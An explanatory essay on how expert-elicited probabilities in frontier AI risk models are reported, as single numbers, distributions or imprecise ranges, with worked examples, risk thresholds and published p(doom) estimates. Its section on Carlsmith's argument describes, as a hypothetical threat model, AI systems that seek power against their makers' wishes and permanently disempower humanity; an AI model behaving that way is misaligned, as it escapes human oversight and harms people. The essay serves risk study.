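# Reporting elicited AI harm probabilities as single numbers, distributions or imprecise probabilities

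## Elicited harm probabilities and the ways to report them

A risk model for frontier AI calculates how likely the most capable general-purpose AI systems are to contribute to some serious harm, and how large that harm would be. The harms considered are mostly cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. The worst of these have rarely or never happened, so many of the numbers in the model are elicited probabilities, which experts supply by judgment through a structured procedure rather than by counting past events. A panel of experts can report its result as a single number, as a probability distribution that shows how much weight it puts on each possible value, or as a range within which it favours no particular value.

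Regulators have begun to ask for these estimates but say little about their form. The Code of Practice under the EU AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code does not define these methods and that the field has no consensus on what they are.

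### The parts of a risk model

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), writing for the research group SaferAI, set out a common structure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They start from one concrete scenario, such as a criminal gang that uses an AI model to plant ransomware in a small company's network, and multiply three terms:

$$R = N \times P \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts in a year, $P$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the harm from one success, in dollars or deaths. For deliberate misuse, they split $N$ further into the number of actors and the attempts per actor, because AI can lead new people to try and let experienced attackers try more often.

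$P$ is itself a chain. The attacker has to get into the network, run code there, gain administrator rights, and so on. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), who use the same three-part formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, define each step's probability as conditional on the success of all the steps before it:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_K$$

Multiplying the steps' conditional probabilities follows the chain rule, so the steps don't have to be independent. This works only if the experts actually answer the conditional question. Sometimes an attacker has two routes through one step, such as phishing and a software flaw. If the routes are independent, the step's probability is one minus the chance that both fail, so routes with chances of 20% and 10% combine to 28%.

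Suppose twenty gangs make five attempts each in a year, so $N$ is 100. The three steps in an attempt have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, so $P$ is 0.06 and an average of six attempts succeed each year. If each success causes $2 million of harm, the expected harm is $12 million a year. To find what AI adds, the modeller works through the chain twice, once for attackers without AI and once for attackers with it, and subtracts the first result from the second.

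If there is one serious attempt to cause a catastrophe every five years, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.0002 a year. An expected count this far below one is practically equal to the probability of at least one catastrophe in the year, here 2 in 10,000.

### Why the numbers come from experts

Jackson and colleagues sort the possible inputs into experimental data, historical data and expert judgment. The experimental data come mainly from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A benchmark can show that an AI system has some capability, but not how often people will use that capability to do harm, or with what result. Historical data are scarce because the catastrophes that the modellers hope to prevent have not occurred, and nobody has documented the near misses well.

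Data are scarcer in some domains than in others. Anterola and colleagues could anchor their cyber model to an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024 as a lower bound. But the success probabilities and attack volumes underlying that total are their own illustrative values, and they say that a mature version of the model would use elicited estimates and better data. They tried the same structure on biological risk and concluded that there was too little evidence to support any quantitative threshold. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk, but the actual risk could be well below it.

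The shortage also affects experts. Jackson and colleagues observe that people with no data to calibrate on struggle to give informed judgments. They attribute the growing reliance on elicitation partly to the need to make up for inadequate tests. An elicited probability can therefore be poor even when it is the best input available.

### Questions for the expert

Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after learning what the others think. Each expert first makes an estimate alone and writes down reasons for it. The group then discusses the answers and everyone estimates again, though nobody has to agree with the others or change their estimate. The organisers combine the second-round answers.

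For each quantity the expert answers four questions, in this order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that your range captures the true value?

This sequence is meant to reduce overconfidence. Each question also fixes a level of AI capability. An expert might have to suppose that a certain coding task is the hardest one an AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten, and then estimate how likely a cybercrime group with full access to that model is to develop a given type of malware. Murray and colleagues aim for about five capability levels per quantity, so a risk model with twenty quantities can require 400 answers from each expert in each round. A single risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

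In the team's own baseline for a ransomware scenario, for example, the best guess for the step at which the attacker's code runs on the victim's machines is 50%, with a range of 20% to 90%. The estimate comes with a warning that the source material is weak.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Someone who has just moved to a new town does not know how often the morning bus runs late. It could be one day in twenty or one day in three. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and a few months of taking the bus will remove most of it. Once she learns that the bus is late one day in five, she still cannot say whether it will be late tomorrow. This is aleatory uncertainty, the variation that remains even when the probabilities are known.

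An expert's range of 20% to 90% could express either aleatory or epistemic uncertainty. Some attempts are more likely to succeed than others because attackers differ in skill and victims differ in their defences, and this variation is aleatory. The expert's uncertainty about the average chance across all attempts is epistemic. Murray and colleagues want only the epistemic part. They instruct language models standing in for human experts to give the mean success probability across all attempts, and an interval that reflects confidence in that estimate, not variance within a population. An expert who misreads the question and reports the variation between attempts will give a range that looks much the same.

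The word "distribution" can also cause confusion, because the distribution may be over the severity of harm or over a probability. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts, the experts spread their probability for each risk over severity levels from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. Each expert therefore gave a single number for the chance of catastrophic harm. A distribution over that probability would show how unsure the expert was of the number.

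### Three formats

A point estimate is a single number for an uncertain quantity. It may be the mean, the median or the most likely value, and these can differ widely. For example, a quantity that is probably small but might be huge has a mean well above its median. A point estimate alone doesn't show how much its author knows. If it leads readers to think the author knows more than they do, the report has false precision. Extra decimal places make this worse, but round numbers can also cause it.

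A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability or frequency. In the bus example, the newcomer's distribution gives a weight to each possible frequency, such as one day in twenty, one in five or one in three. In a risk model, analysts usually get the distribution of the final result by Monte Carlo simulation, in which they draw many random values for each uncertain input and calculate the result each time. From this distribution they can calculate a credible interval, a range that holds a stated share of the weight. A 90% credible interval usually runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

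The third format comes from imprecise probability, a family of theories that represent belief with more than one probability distribution. These distributions form a credal set, and the person who holds the belief prefers none of them to another. The lowest and highest probabilities that the set gives an event are the ends of the credal interval for that event. This format suits deep uncertainty, in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or probabilities. Murray and colleagues grant that imprecise methods represent interval-valued beliefs cleanly, but they chose another approach for their own models, partly because the computation can be demanding.

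An expert's answers to the four elicitation questions can be reported as a single number, a distribution or a set of distributions. Suppose an expert estimates the probability that an attempt gets past one step of an attack, giving a low of 20%, a high of 90%, a best guess of 50%, and 90% confidence that the range contains the true value. An analyst can report only the 50%, or fit a smooth curve to the answers, which adds an assumption about its shape. The analyst can also keep every distribution that puts 90% of its weight between 20% and 90%, wherever the remaining 10% falls. If the best guess adds no constraint, the probability that the next attempt gets past this step lies anywhere from 18% (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 0%) to 91% (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 100%). Further judgments, such as that the curve has a single peak near 50%, would narrow that interval.

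Credible and credal intervals are easy to confuse in print because both can be written as the same range, such as "10% to 40%" for the chance that an attacker's order gets past a laboratory supplier's screening.

Panel A has a single second-order distribution over the true rate, with a 90% credible interval of 10% to 40%. The panel's probability that the next order gets through is the mean of that distribution, say 23%. It also assigns a 5% probability to the true rate being above 40%. If the panel reported a 50% interval instead, the same distribution would give roughly 17% to 29%.

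Panel B has several models of how screening works and no grounds for ranking them. The chance for the next order is 10% under the most optimistic model and 40% under the most pessimistic, so Panel B reports "between 10% and 40%", without treating values in the middle as more likely than values near the ends. This range has no 5% tail above 40% and no 50% version. Panel A can narrow its printed range by choosing a different percentage, but Panel B can narrow its range only by ruling out one of the extreme models, which takes evidence or argument.

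### Risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the maximum level of risk that a regulator, company or society decides in advance to accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call this a risk threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and cite two established numerical thresholds from other industries.

The figure from US aviation is one in a billion per flight hour. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applies it separately to each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. Murray and colleagues convert it to one such event in 114,155 aircraft-years. The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), replaced the 1988 circular that both groups cite. It does not have the force of law, and its standard is looser than a strict limit of one in a billion, since the average probability need only be "on the order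 of" one in a billion or less, and a result within a factor of three can pass.

The consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), classes a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues give the 1 in 10,000 figure per plant-year, but in the draft it is one person's risk per year. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the draft sets a level ten times stricter, 1 in 100,000 a year for the whole site. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR's announcement, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), gave December 2026 as the expected date of the final version.

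The newer AI statutes specify a size of harm instead. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. That definition includes no yearly probability to compare an estimate with.

Where a risk tolerance exists, a point estimate shows whether the estimated risk is above or below it. A second-order distribution also gives the probability that the true risk exceeds the tolerance, called the exceedance probability.

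### A running case

In this invented example, a panel of experts has estimated the probability that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe within a year.

| | Yearly probability | Per million |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's 5th percentile | 6 in a million | 6 |
| Panel's median | 6 in 100,000 | 60 |
| Panel's 95th percentile | 6 in 10,000 | 600 |
| Risk tolerance | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The panel's range runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median. The tolerance is the same number as the UK limit on one person's risk of death. That makes it a convenient round figure, but also a lenient one, because ONR would hold an accident with a hundred deaths to 1 in 100,000.

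The panel could report a point estimate of "6 in 100,000". A distribution would be a full curve, but the table gives only three points on it, so anyone who uses the case in a calculation has to assume a shape for the rest. An imprecise report would require a set of distributions that the panel declines to rank, and the table contains no such set. If the probabilities of a catastrophe under that set ranged from 6 in a million to 6 in 10,000, the printed range would be identical to the 90% credible interval, and readers could distinguish the two claims only by the label.

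## The case for reporting a single number

The newcomer who doesn't know how often her bus runs late can still say how likely it is to be late tomorrow. If she gives equal weight to three possible frequencies, 5%, 20% and 33%, her probability is their average, 19%. A neighbour who knows from years of records that the bus is late on 19% of days would give the same probability. If they both have to catch the same train tomorrow, they should leave home at the same time, even though the neighbour knows far more about the bus. The case for reporting a single number starts from the fact that people with such different knowledge can have the same probability and should make the same decision.

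### The total-probability argument

Let $\theta$ be the true rate of some harmful event $E$, and let $f(\theta)$ be a panel's second-order distribution over that rate. Then

$$P(E) = \int_0^1 P(E \mid \theta)\, f(\theta)\, d\theta = \int_0^1 \theta\, f(\theta)\, d\theta = \bar\theta$$

The first step uses the law of total probability to average the chance of the event over every possible value of the rate. The second step holds because someone who knew the rate was $\theta$ would give the event a probability of $\theta$. The result is $\bar\theta$, the mean of the distribution.

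Now suppose that a regulator is considering an action that is worth $u_1$ if the event happens and $u_0$ if it doesn't. The expected value of the action is

$$\int_0^1 \left[\theta u_1 + (1-\theta) u_0\right] f(\theta)\, d\theta = \bar\theta u_1 + (1-\bar\theta) u_0$$

The shape of the distribution doesn't affect the choice of someone who maximises expected value. Two panels with the same mean lead that person to the same decision, even if one panel's range is a hundred times wider than the other's.

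*Uncertainty about Probability* (Howard, 1988) makes this argument about nuclear power plant failures. Howard treats the uncertain quantity as a "definitive number", meaning the number you would adopt as your probability if you learned it. Consistency then requires you to use the mean of its distribution, both as your probability for a single occurrence and in any decision you have to make without further information. Howard explicitly rejects the median, which others had suggested.

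*The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials with Nonlinear Utilities* (Myers, 1993) quotes Peter Cheeseman's claim that a point value and a full density always lead to the same decision, and Henry Kyburg's that second-order probabilities "have nothing to contribute conceptually". Myers accepts Cheeseman's claim for a single trial but not for repeated trials.

The argument also applies only if the panel has a distribution to average. A panel with only a credal set has no mean, so a separate argument, such as the philosopher Adam Elga's, is needed to show that it should still settle on one probability.

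### Ranking and scoring

People with limited money have to rank risks. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of 67 published claims about threats to humanity's survival, argues that nobody can set priorities or trade one risk against another without quantifying them. Single numbers can always be ranked, but ranges often can't. A range of 1% to 10% is neither above nor below a range of 3% to 5%, so a ministry that can fund only one programme needs another rule to choose between them.

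A single number is also easy to score once the outcome is in. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, and lower is better. For a forecaster whose second-order distribution has mean $\bar\theta$, the expected score of reporting $q$ is

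$$\bar\theta(1-q)^2 + (1-\bar\theta)q^2$$

This is lowest at $q = \bar\theta$. The forecaster does best by reporting the mean, whatever the width of the distribution.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts in this way, using those that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But these were near-term questions, and scoring is much less useful for the risks that matter most here. If one panel puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 6 in 100,000 and another at 1.6 in 10,000, the year will almost certainly pass without one and both panels will get nearly perfect scores. It would take thousands of years of outcomes to show which panel was more accurate.

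### Carlsmith's 5%

Even a number that nobody can score for accuracy gives critics something definite to disagree with. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put numbers on his argument even though he considered its wording too loose for proper forecasting. He thought a rough figure would convey his best guess better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive.

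His argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some task that confers power, such as scientific research or hacking, and that make plans with an understanding of how power would help them. He breaks the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting, to estimate the probabilities of the same steps. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their median estimates with his own.

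| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power against their makers' wishes but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way, with damage of, say, over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
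| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six steps | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps, which multiply to 42% with their numbers and 21% with his. A reader couldn't tell this from their overall estimate, which was lower than his because of the last three steps. Those multiply to 0.5% with their numbers and 25% with his. Some of that gap isn't about AI, because the sixth step is about how bad it would be for humanity to lose power, which Carlsmith regards as largely a philosophical question. He couldn't have located the disagreement like this if either side had answered in words.

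In the last two rows of the table, the superforecasters' medians for the separate steps multiply to 0.2%, but the median of their overall estimates was 1%. The product of a group's medians for each step can differ from its median for the whole, so someone who reports "the superforecasters' number" has to say which calculation produced it.

Carlsmith published his 5% estimate in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note that it had risen to more than 10%, which is a lower bound rather than a single number. Because the earlier figure was public, readers could see that he had at least doubled it. But the note has no new values for the six steps, so they couldn't see where he had changed his mind.

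He was also open about how unstable the 5% was. Low values for every step gave a product of about 1%, and high values gave about 40% (drawing the inputs from distributions narrows this range somewhat). His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The 5% is in the report's abstract, while these ranges are in a footnote near the end.

Other people have put very different numbers into the same steps. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table of estimates up to 2023, includes Nate Soares's 2021 estimate of 77%, which he made with Carlsmith's model. Beard and colleagues describe a more extreme case from biology, in which two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from experiments that make influenza more dangerous. Their answers were more than seven orders of magnitude apart,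 and someone who read only one would not have known that the other was so different.

### Estimates from 2026

Single numbers have become more common in public debate, often as "p(doom)", slang for someone's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several, including about 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Some entries are ranges, such as 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton. He told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess".

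Even one person's estimate can change when others report it. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gave the estimate as more than 10%. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, identified the researcher as Evan Hubinger and gave the estimate as 10% within ten years.

Surveys define the question more carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median AI expert gave this a 5% probability by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly until 2030, and 1% if it progresses slowly. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) asked about human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer from its 59 respondents,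 who the organisers acknowledge were self-selected, was 25%.

Ranking the 5% against the 25%, or either against Carlsmith's 5%, would be a mistake because the estimates differ in the event, the deadline and the assumed speed of progress. Single numbers are easy to compare only when they are estimates for the same question, and the numbers alone don't show whether they are.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, a forum post from 2026, shows both the use and the danger of committing to a figure. A year earlier its author had published an estimate of 3.38%, and the new post goes through the reasons for the change. The author's own multi-step model had moved only from 37.5% to 42.22%. Most of the increase came from a decision to stop discounting the model's result so heavily. The new headline figure gives 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for a catastrophe by 2050, and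 40% to the model:

$$0.6 \times 0.88\% + 0.4 \times 42.22\% = 17.42\%$$

The author admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary. With the previous year's 80% weight on the superforecasters, the same formula gives 9.1%. Reporting the estimate to two decimal places is false precision, because one arbitrary choice can nearly halve it. But an author who had written "a serious risk" both times would not have had to explain the change, and readers would not have learned that the discount mattered more than the year's evidence about AI.

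### Which number to report

In the survey of AI safety leaders, the mean answer was 34%, well above the median of 25%, because some respondents gave very high figures. Each respondent gave one number, so this gap reflects differences between people. The mean and median of a single panel's distribution can also differ, and for rare catastrophes the gap can be much larger.

The running case has a median of 6 in 100,000 a year and a 90% credible interval that runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median. Suppose that the distribution is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. Write $m$ for the median and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the logarithm. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its centre, so

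$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 10}{1.645} = 1.40, \qquad \sigma^2 = 1.96$$

The mode, or most likely value, is where the density is highest. The density of a lognormal is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{x}\exp\left(-\frac{(\ln x - \ln m)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives $\ln x = \ln m - \sigma^2$. The mean follows from the standard formula for the average of an exponentiated bell curve, $m\,e^{\sigma^2/2}$.

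| | Formula | Yearly probability | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | $m\,e^{-\sigma^2}$ | 8.5 in a million | 8th |
| Median | $m$ | 6 in 100,000 | 50th |
| Mean | $m\,e^{\sigma^2/2}$ | 1.6 in 10,000 | 76th |

The mean is 19 times the mode. A panel that reported only its "best guess" could be referring to the mean, the median or the mode, and these would lead to different conclusions because only the mean is above the tolerance of 1 in 10,000.

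The mode is the worst choice for a reader who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is. Under the panel's distribution, the odds are more than ten to one that the true risk is higher than this "most likely value". The mode also depends on the scale the expert thinks in. On a logarithmic scale, where each power of ten takes up the same space, the curve peaks at the median, so two experts with the same beliefs could give "most likely" values of 8.5 in a million and 6 in 100,000.

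In the third question of their elicitation procedure, Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess but don't specify whether that means the mode, median or mean of the expert's uncertainty. They do ask for the mean success rate across all attempts, but that mean is taken over attackers and victims, so an expert who is unsure of it can still answer with any of the three.

The total-probability argument implies that the single number should be the mean of the panel's beliefs about the rate. If someone asks the panel for the probability of a catastrophe next year, the consistent answer is therefore 1.6 in 10,000. An answer of 6 in 100,000 is the median of those beliefs and understates the probability by a factor of 2.7.

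The mean depends heavily on the part of the distribution that the panel knows least about. In the running case, the top 5% of the distribution accounts for 40% of the mean. If the panel had kept the same median but widened its range to run from a twentieth of the median to twenty times the median, the mean would have roughly doubled, to 3.2 in 10,000. This is a problem for anyone who prefers a single number on the grounds that experts can't describe their uncertainty well, because experts have to describe it anyway to report the right number.

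### Repeated exposure

Suppose that the yearly risk of some accident is either zero or 2%, that it stays the same from year to year, and that a panel gives the two possibilities equal odds. Its probability for next year is 1%. For the next hundred years, the probability of at least one accident is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \left(1 - 0.98^{100}\right) = 43\%$$

If the panel had known the yearly risk to be exactly 1%, the answer would have been

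$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 63\%$$

Both panels would report a 1% probability for next year and expect an average of one accident over the century. But the uncertain panel expects accidents to bunch together in the world where the risk is real, so it gives a lower probability than the other panel to at least one accident and a slightly higher probability to two or more (30% against 26%). If every accident does the same harm, the expected harm is equal for both panels. If the first accident ends civilisation, later ones add no harm, and a reader who compounds the uncertain panel's 1% over a century will overstate the danger.

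Myers obtained the same pattern with a simulated computer program that makes 100 attempts at a task, gaining a point for each success and losing one for each failure. In one version the chance of success is 50%. In the other it is either 25% or 75%, with equal probability, and stays the same for all 100 attempts. The average score is zero in both versions, but in the second the scores cluster well below zero and well above it. The two versions call for different decisions if the user cares about something other than the average, such as whether the score ever falls to a disastrous level.

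This result depends on the unknown rate staying fixed. If the rate were redrawn every year, with equal chances of zero and 2%, each year would carry an independent 1% risk and the risk over the century would go back to 63%. Much of the uncertainty in an AI risk model is probably closer to a fixed unknown rate. If experts have misjudged how much an AI model helps an attacker, the mistake affects every attack with that model.

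Howard's general rule is that the probability of $r$ events in $n$ trials depends on the first $n$ moments of the distribution, which are the averages of $\theta$, $\theta^2$ and so on up to $\theta^n$. For example, the probability of an accident in both of the next two years is the average of $\theta^2$. This is 2 in 10,000 when the risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, and 1 in 10,000 when it is known to be 1%.

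The size of the correction varies widely. In the running case, compounding the mean gives a probability of about 1.6% for at least one catastrophe in a century, while treating the true rate as fixed but unknown gives about 1.5%. At such low rates, a second catastrophe is so unlikely that the bunching hardly matters. Compounding the mean gives a poor estimate only when the exposure is long enough, or the risk high enough, for the event to be fairly likely under some of the rates the panel considers possible.

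### Learning before acting

A panel that is unsure of the rate should also change its number as the years pass. In the example with zero and 2%, one accident rules out zero and raises the probability for the following year from 1% to 2%. Fifty years without an accident would lower it to about 0.5%. A panel that knew the risk to be 1% would stay at 1% in both cases. Similarly, in Howard's nuclear example, a failure at one plant in a group can significantly raise the probability of failure at a second.

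This makes it valuable to find out more before acting. Suppose the accident would cost $100 billion, and a $1.2 billion safeguard would prevent it for one year. At a probability of 1%, the expected loss is $1 billion, so the safeguard isn't worth its price. But if a study could first reveal the true rate, the buyer would pay for the safeguard only if the rate was 2%, and the average cost would fall to $0.6 billion. The study is therefore worth up to $400 million. It would be worth nothing if everyone already knew that the risk was exactly 1%, but the panel would report the same 1% for next year in both cases.

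Defenders of the single number can accept all of this arithmetic. The 43% is also a single number, the mean of the hundred-year probability over the panel's distribution. The 63% was wrong because somebody calculated the mean for one question and used it to answer another. "Study first, then decide" is one more option for the buyer, with an expected cost of $0.6 billion plus the price of the study. On this view, every decision has a correct mean, and the analyst's job is to calculate it.

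The reply is sound if the analyst knows the decision. But published risk estimates have many readers, and a reader who sees only "1% next year" can't recover either the 43% or the value of the study. Myers points out that people often can't tell in advance whether they will have to repeat an action. A panel could print more means, for one year, two years, ten years and so on, but by Howard's rule each added year brings in one more moment of the distribution. If the panel printed enough of them, it would be publishing its whole distribution in an inconvenient form.

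## The case for reporting a full distribution

If a panel publishes its whole distribution, each reader can calculate whichever mean they need. Risk analysts argued for publishing full distributions in the debate over nuclear power, decades before anyone tried to model the risks of frontier AI.

### Probability of frequency

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, attribute much of the long dispute over the meaning of probability to the use of one word for two ideas. They use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, such as the share of mornings on which a bus is late, and "probability" for a person's degree of confidence. They define the scale for confidence by imagining a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. If your probability that a horse will win is 0.632, you are as confident that it will win as you are that you would draw a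 coupon numbered 632 or lower.

Using separate words for probability and frequency lets us speak of the probability of a frequency. A newcomer who gives equal weight to three possible frequencies of her bus being late assigns each a probability of one third. A second-order distribution over the yearly rate of a catastrophe likewise assigns probability to frequencies, but over a continuous range.

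Kaplan and Garrick also reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, because it can give a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same score. They start instead from a list of scenarios, each with a likelihood and an amount of damage. Sorting the list by damage gives a risk curve, which shows how likely the damage is to reach any given level. They write that a single number is "not a big enough concept" for risk, and neither is a single curve. Describing risk takes a family of curves, because nobody knows exactly where the true one lies. For example, an accident with over 100 deaths might have a yearly frequency of 1 in 10 million on the lowest curve and 1 in 100,000 on the highest.

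Kaplan and Garrick argue that having few data is a reason to use probability, although people often cite it as a reason not to. They describe statistics as the science of handling data and probability as the science of handling the lack of data.

Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, distinguishes six levels of sophistication in the treatment of uncertainty, from identifying a hazard, through worst cases, plausible upper bounds and best estimates, to a single risk curve and finally a family of curves. An in-depth treatment can be complex and costly, so Paté-Cornell asks when it is justified. Part of the answer is probably that the mean is enough for one known decision that depends only on it, but may not be if the exposure is long or somebody could learn more before acting.

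### What the mean conceals

The table shows three panels that would all report the same probability of a catastrophe next year, 1.6 in 10,000. The middle row is the running example.

| What the panel believes about the yearly rate | Mean | Median | Chance that the rate is above 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 1.6 in 10,000 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 0% |
| It follows the running case's lognormal | 1.6 in 10,000 | 6 in 100,000 | 2.2% |
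| It is zero (98.4% likely) or 1 in 100 (1.6% likely) | 1.6 in 10,000 | 0 | 1.6% |

The panel in the last row thinks there is probably no danger, but that any danger would be enormous. Its uncertainty may depend on one yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain route to a weapon works, which an experiment might settle. The panel in the first row has nothing left to learn about the rate. A reader who sees only the means would treat all three panels alike.

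A distribution for each input also shows where more research would help. Suppose yearly harm is the product of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. Treat each as lognormal and independent of the others. The 90% range for the number of attempts runs from half the median to twice the median. For the chance of success it is a third to three times, and for harm per success a tenth to ten times. Multiplying the inputs adds the variances of their logarithms, which are proportional to

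$$(\ln 2)^2 = 0.48, \qquad (\ln 3)^2 = 1.21, \qquad (\ln 10)^2 = 5.30$$

Harm per success accounts for 76% of the variance in the logarithm of yearly harm, and the number of attempts for only 7%. The range for yearly harm runs from a fourteenth of the median to 14 times the median. Knowing the number of attempts exactly would reduce that factor from 14 to 13, while a study that narrowed harm per success to within a factor of three of its median would reduce it to between five and six. These figures can't be calculated from best guesses for the three inputs alone.

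### From three answers to a curve

SaferAI's method, which Murray and colleagues published in December 2025, builds a distribution of this kind out of the experts' answers to the four elicitation questions. The analysts do the following:

1. Turn each expert's answers about each factor into a low value, a most likely value and a high value.
2. Fit a smooth curve to those values.
3. Pick one expert at random, with equal chances for all.
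4. Draw one value for every factor from that expert's curves, and calculate the yearly harm.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and collect the results.

If the expert is 90% confident in the range, its ends become the 5th and 95th percentiles. The analysts treat the best guess as the mode because, according to a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), experts tend to report the most likely value rather than the mean or median. The study also argues that combining modes across experts and factors is statistically unsound, because the result isn't a meaningful property of the total. Even an analyst who wants to report only a single number, such as the mean of the total, therefore needs more than a best guess for each factor.

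For a probability, the team fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that can lean either way. For a quantity with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, they use the PERT distribution. This is a beta curve stretched between a minimum $a$ and a maximum $b$, with its peak at $m$ and its mean fixed at

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

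The analysts adjust $a$ and $b$ until the curve's percentiles match the expert's range as well as they can.

Steps 3 to 5 are a Monte Carlo simulation. They replace uncertain numbers with distributions, and arithmetic on numbers with the corresponding operations on distributions, a principle Kaplan (1981) set out for risk calculations in general in *On The Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations*.

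Drawing every factor in a simulation run from the same expert changes the result. Suppose Expert A expects 100 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, and Expert B expects 10 attempts, each with a 1% chance. A expects 10 successes a year and B expects 0.1, so a simulation that keeps each expert's answers together averages 5.05. A simulation that drew each factor separately would average about 3, because half of its runs would pair one expert's number of attempts with the other's success rate, a combination that neither expert believes.

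The final distribution is a mixture of the experts' distributions. Its width reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among them, and a reader can't separate the two without seeing the individual distributions. If eight experts put the yearly harm at about $1 million and the ninth puts it at $50 million, the mixture has a long upper tail even if all nine are quite confident in their estimates.

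### Doubt about the average

The simulation has only one loop, and all its randomness comes from the experts' uncertainty about the factors. Its output is a distribution over the average yearly harm, and Murray and colleagues state explicitly that it leaves out the variation in what actually happens from one year to the next.

In the earlier example of a hundred attempts a year, each attempt has a 6% chance of success and each success does $2 million of harm. If everyone knew these figures exactly, the distribution over average yearly harm would be a single spike at $12 million, but the harm in any one year would still vary. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, a 90% range for one year is 2 to 10 successes, or $4 million to $20 million. The distribution over average harm and the distribution over one year's harm differ even more for a catastrophe with a known yearly probability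 of 1 in 10,000, because the harm in almost every year is zero.

A distribution over average annual damage can support a statement such as "we are 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion", which is close to one of Murray and colleagues' examples. They also mention claims about the probability that annual damages exceed some amount, but those hold only if "damages" means expected damages. Estimating the probability that next year's actual losses exceed $1 billion would require a second loop inside the first. The outer loop would draw a set of factors, and the inner loop would simulate many years with those factors. Murray and colleagues list this as a possible extension that they left out to keep the first version simple.

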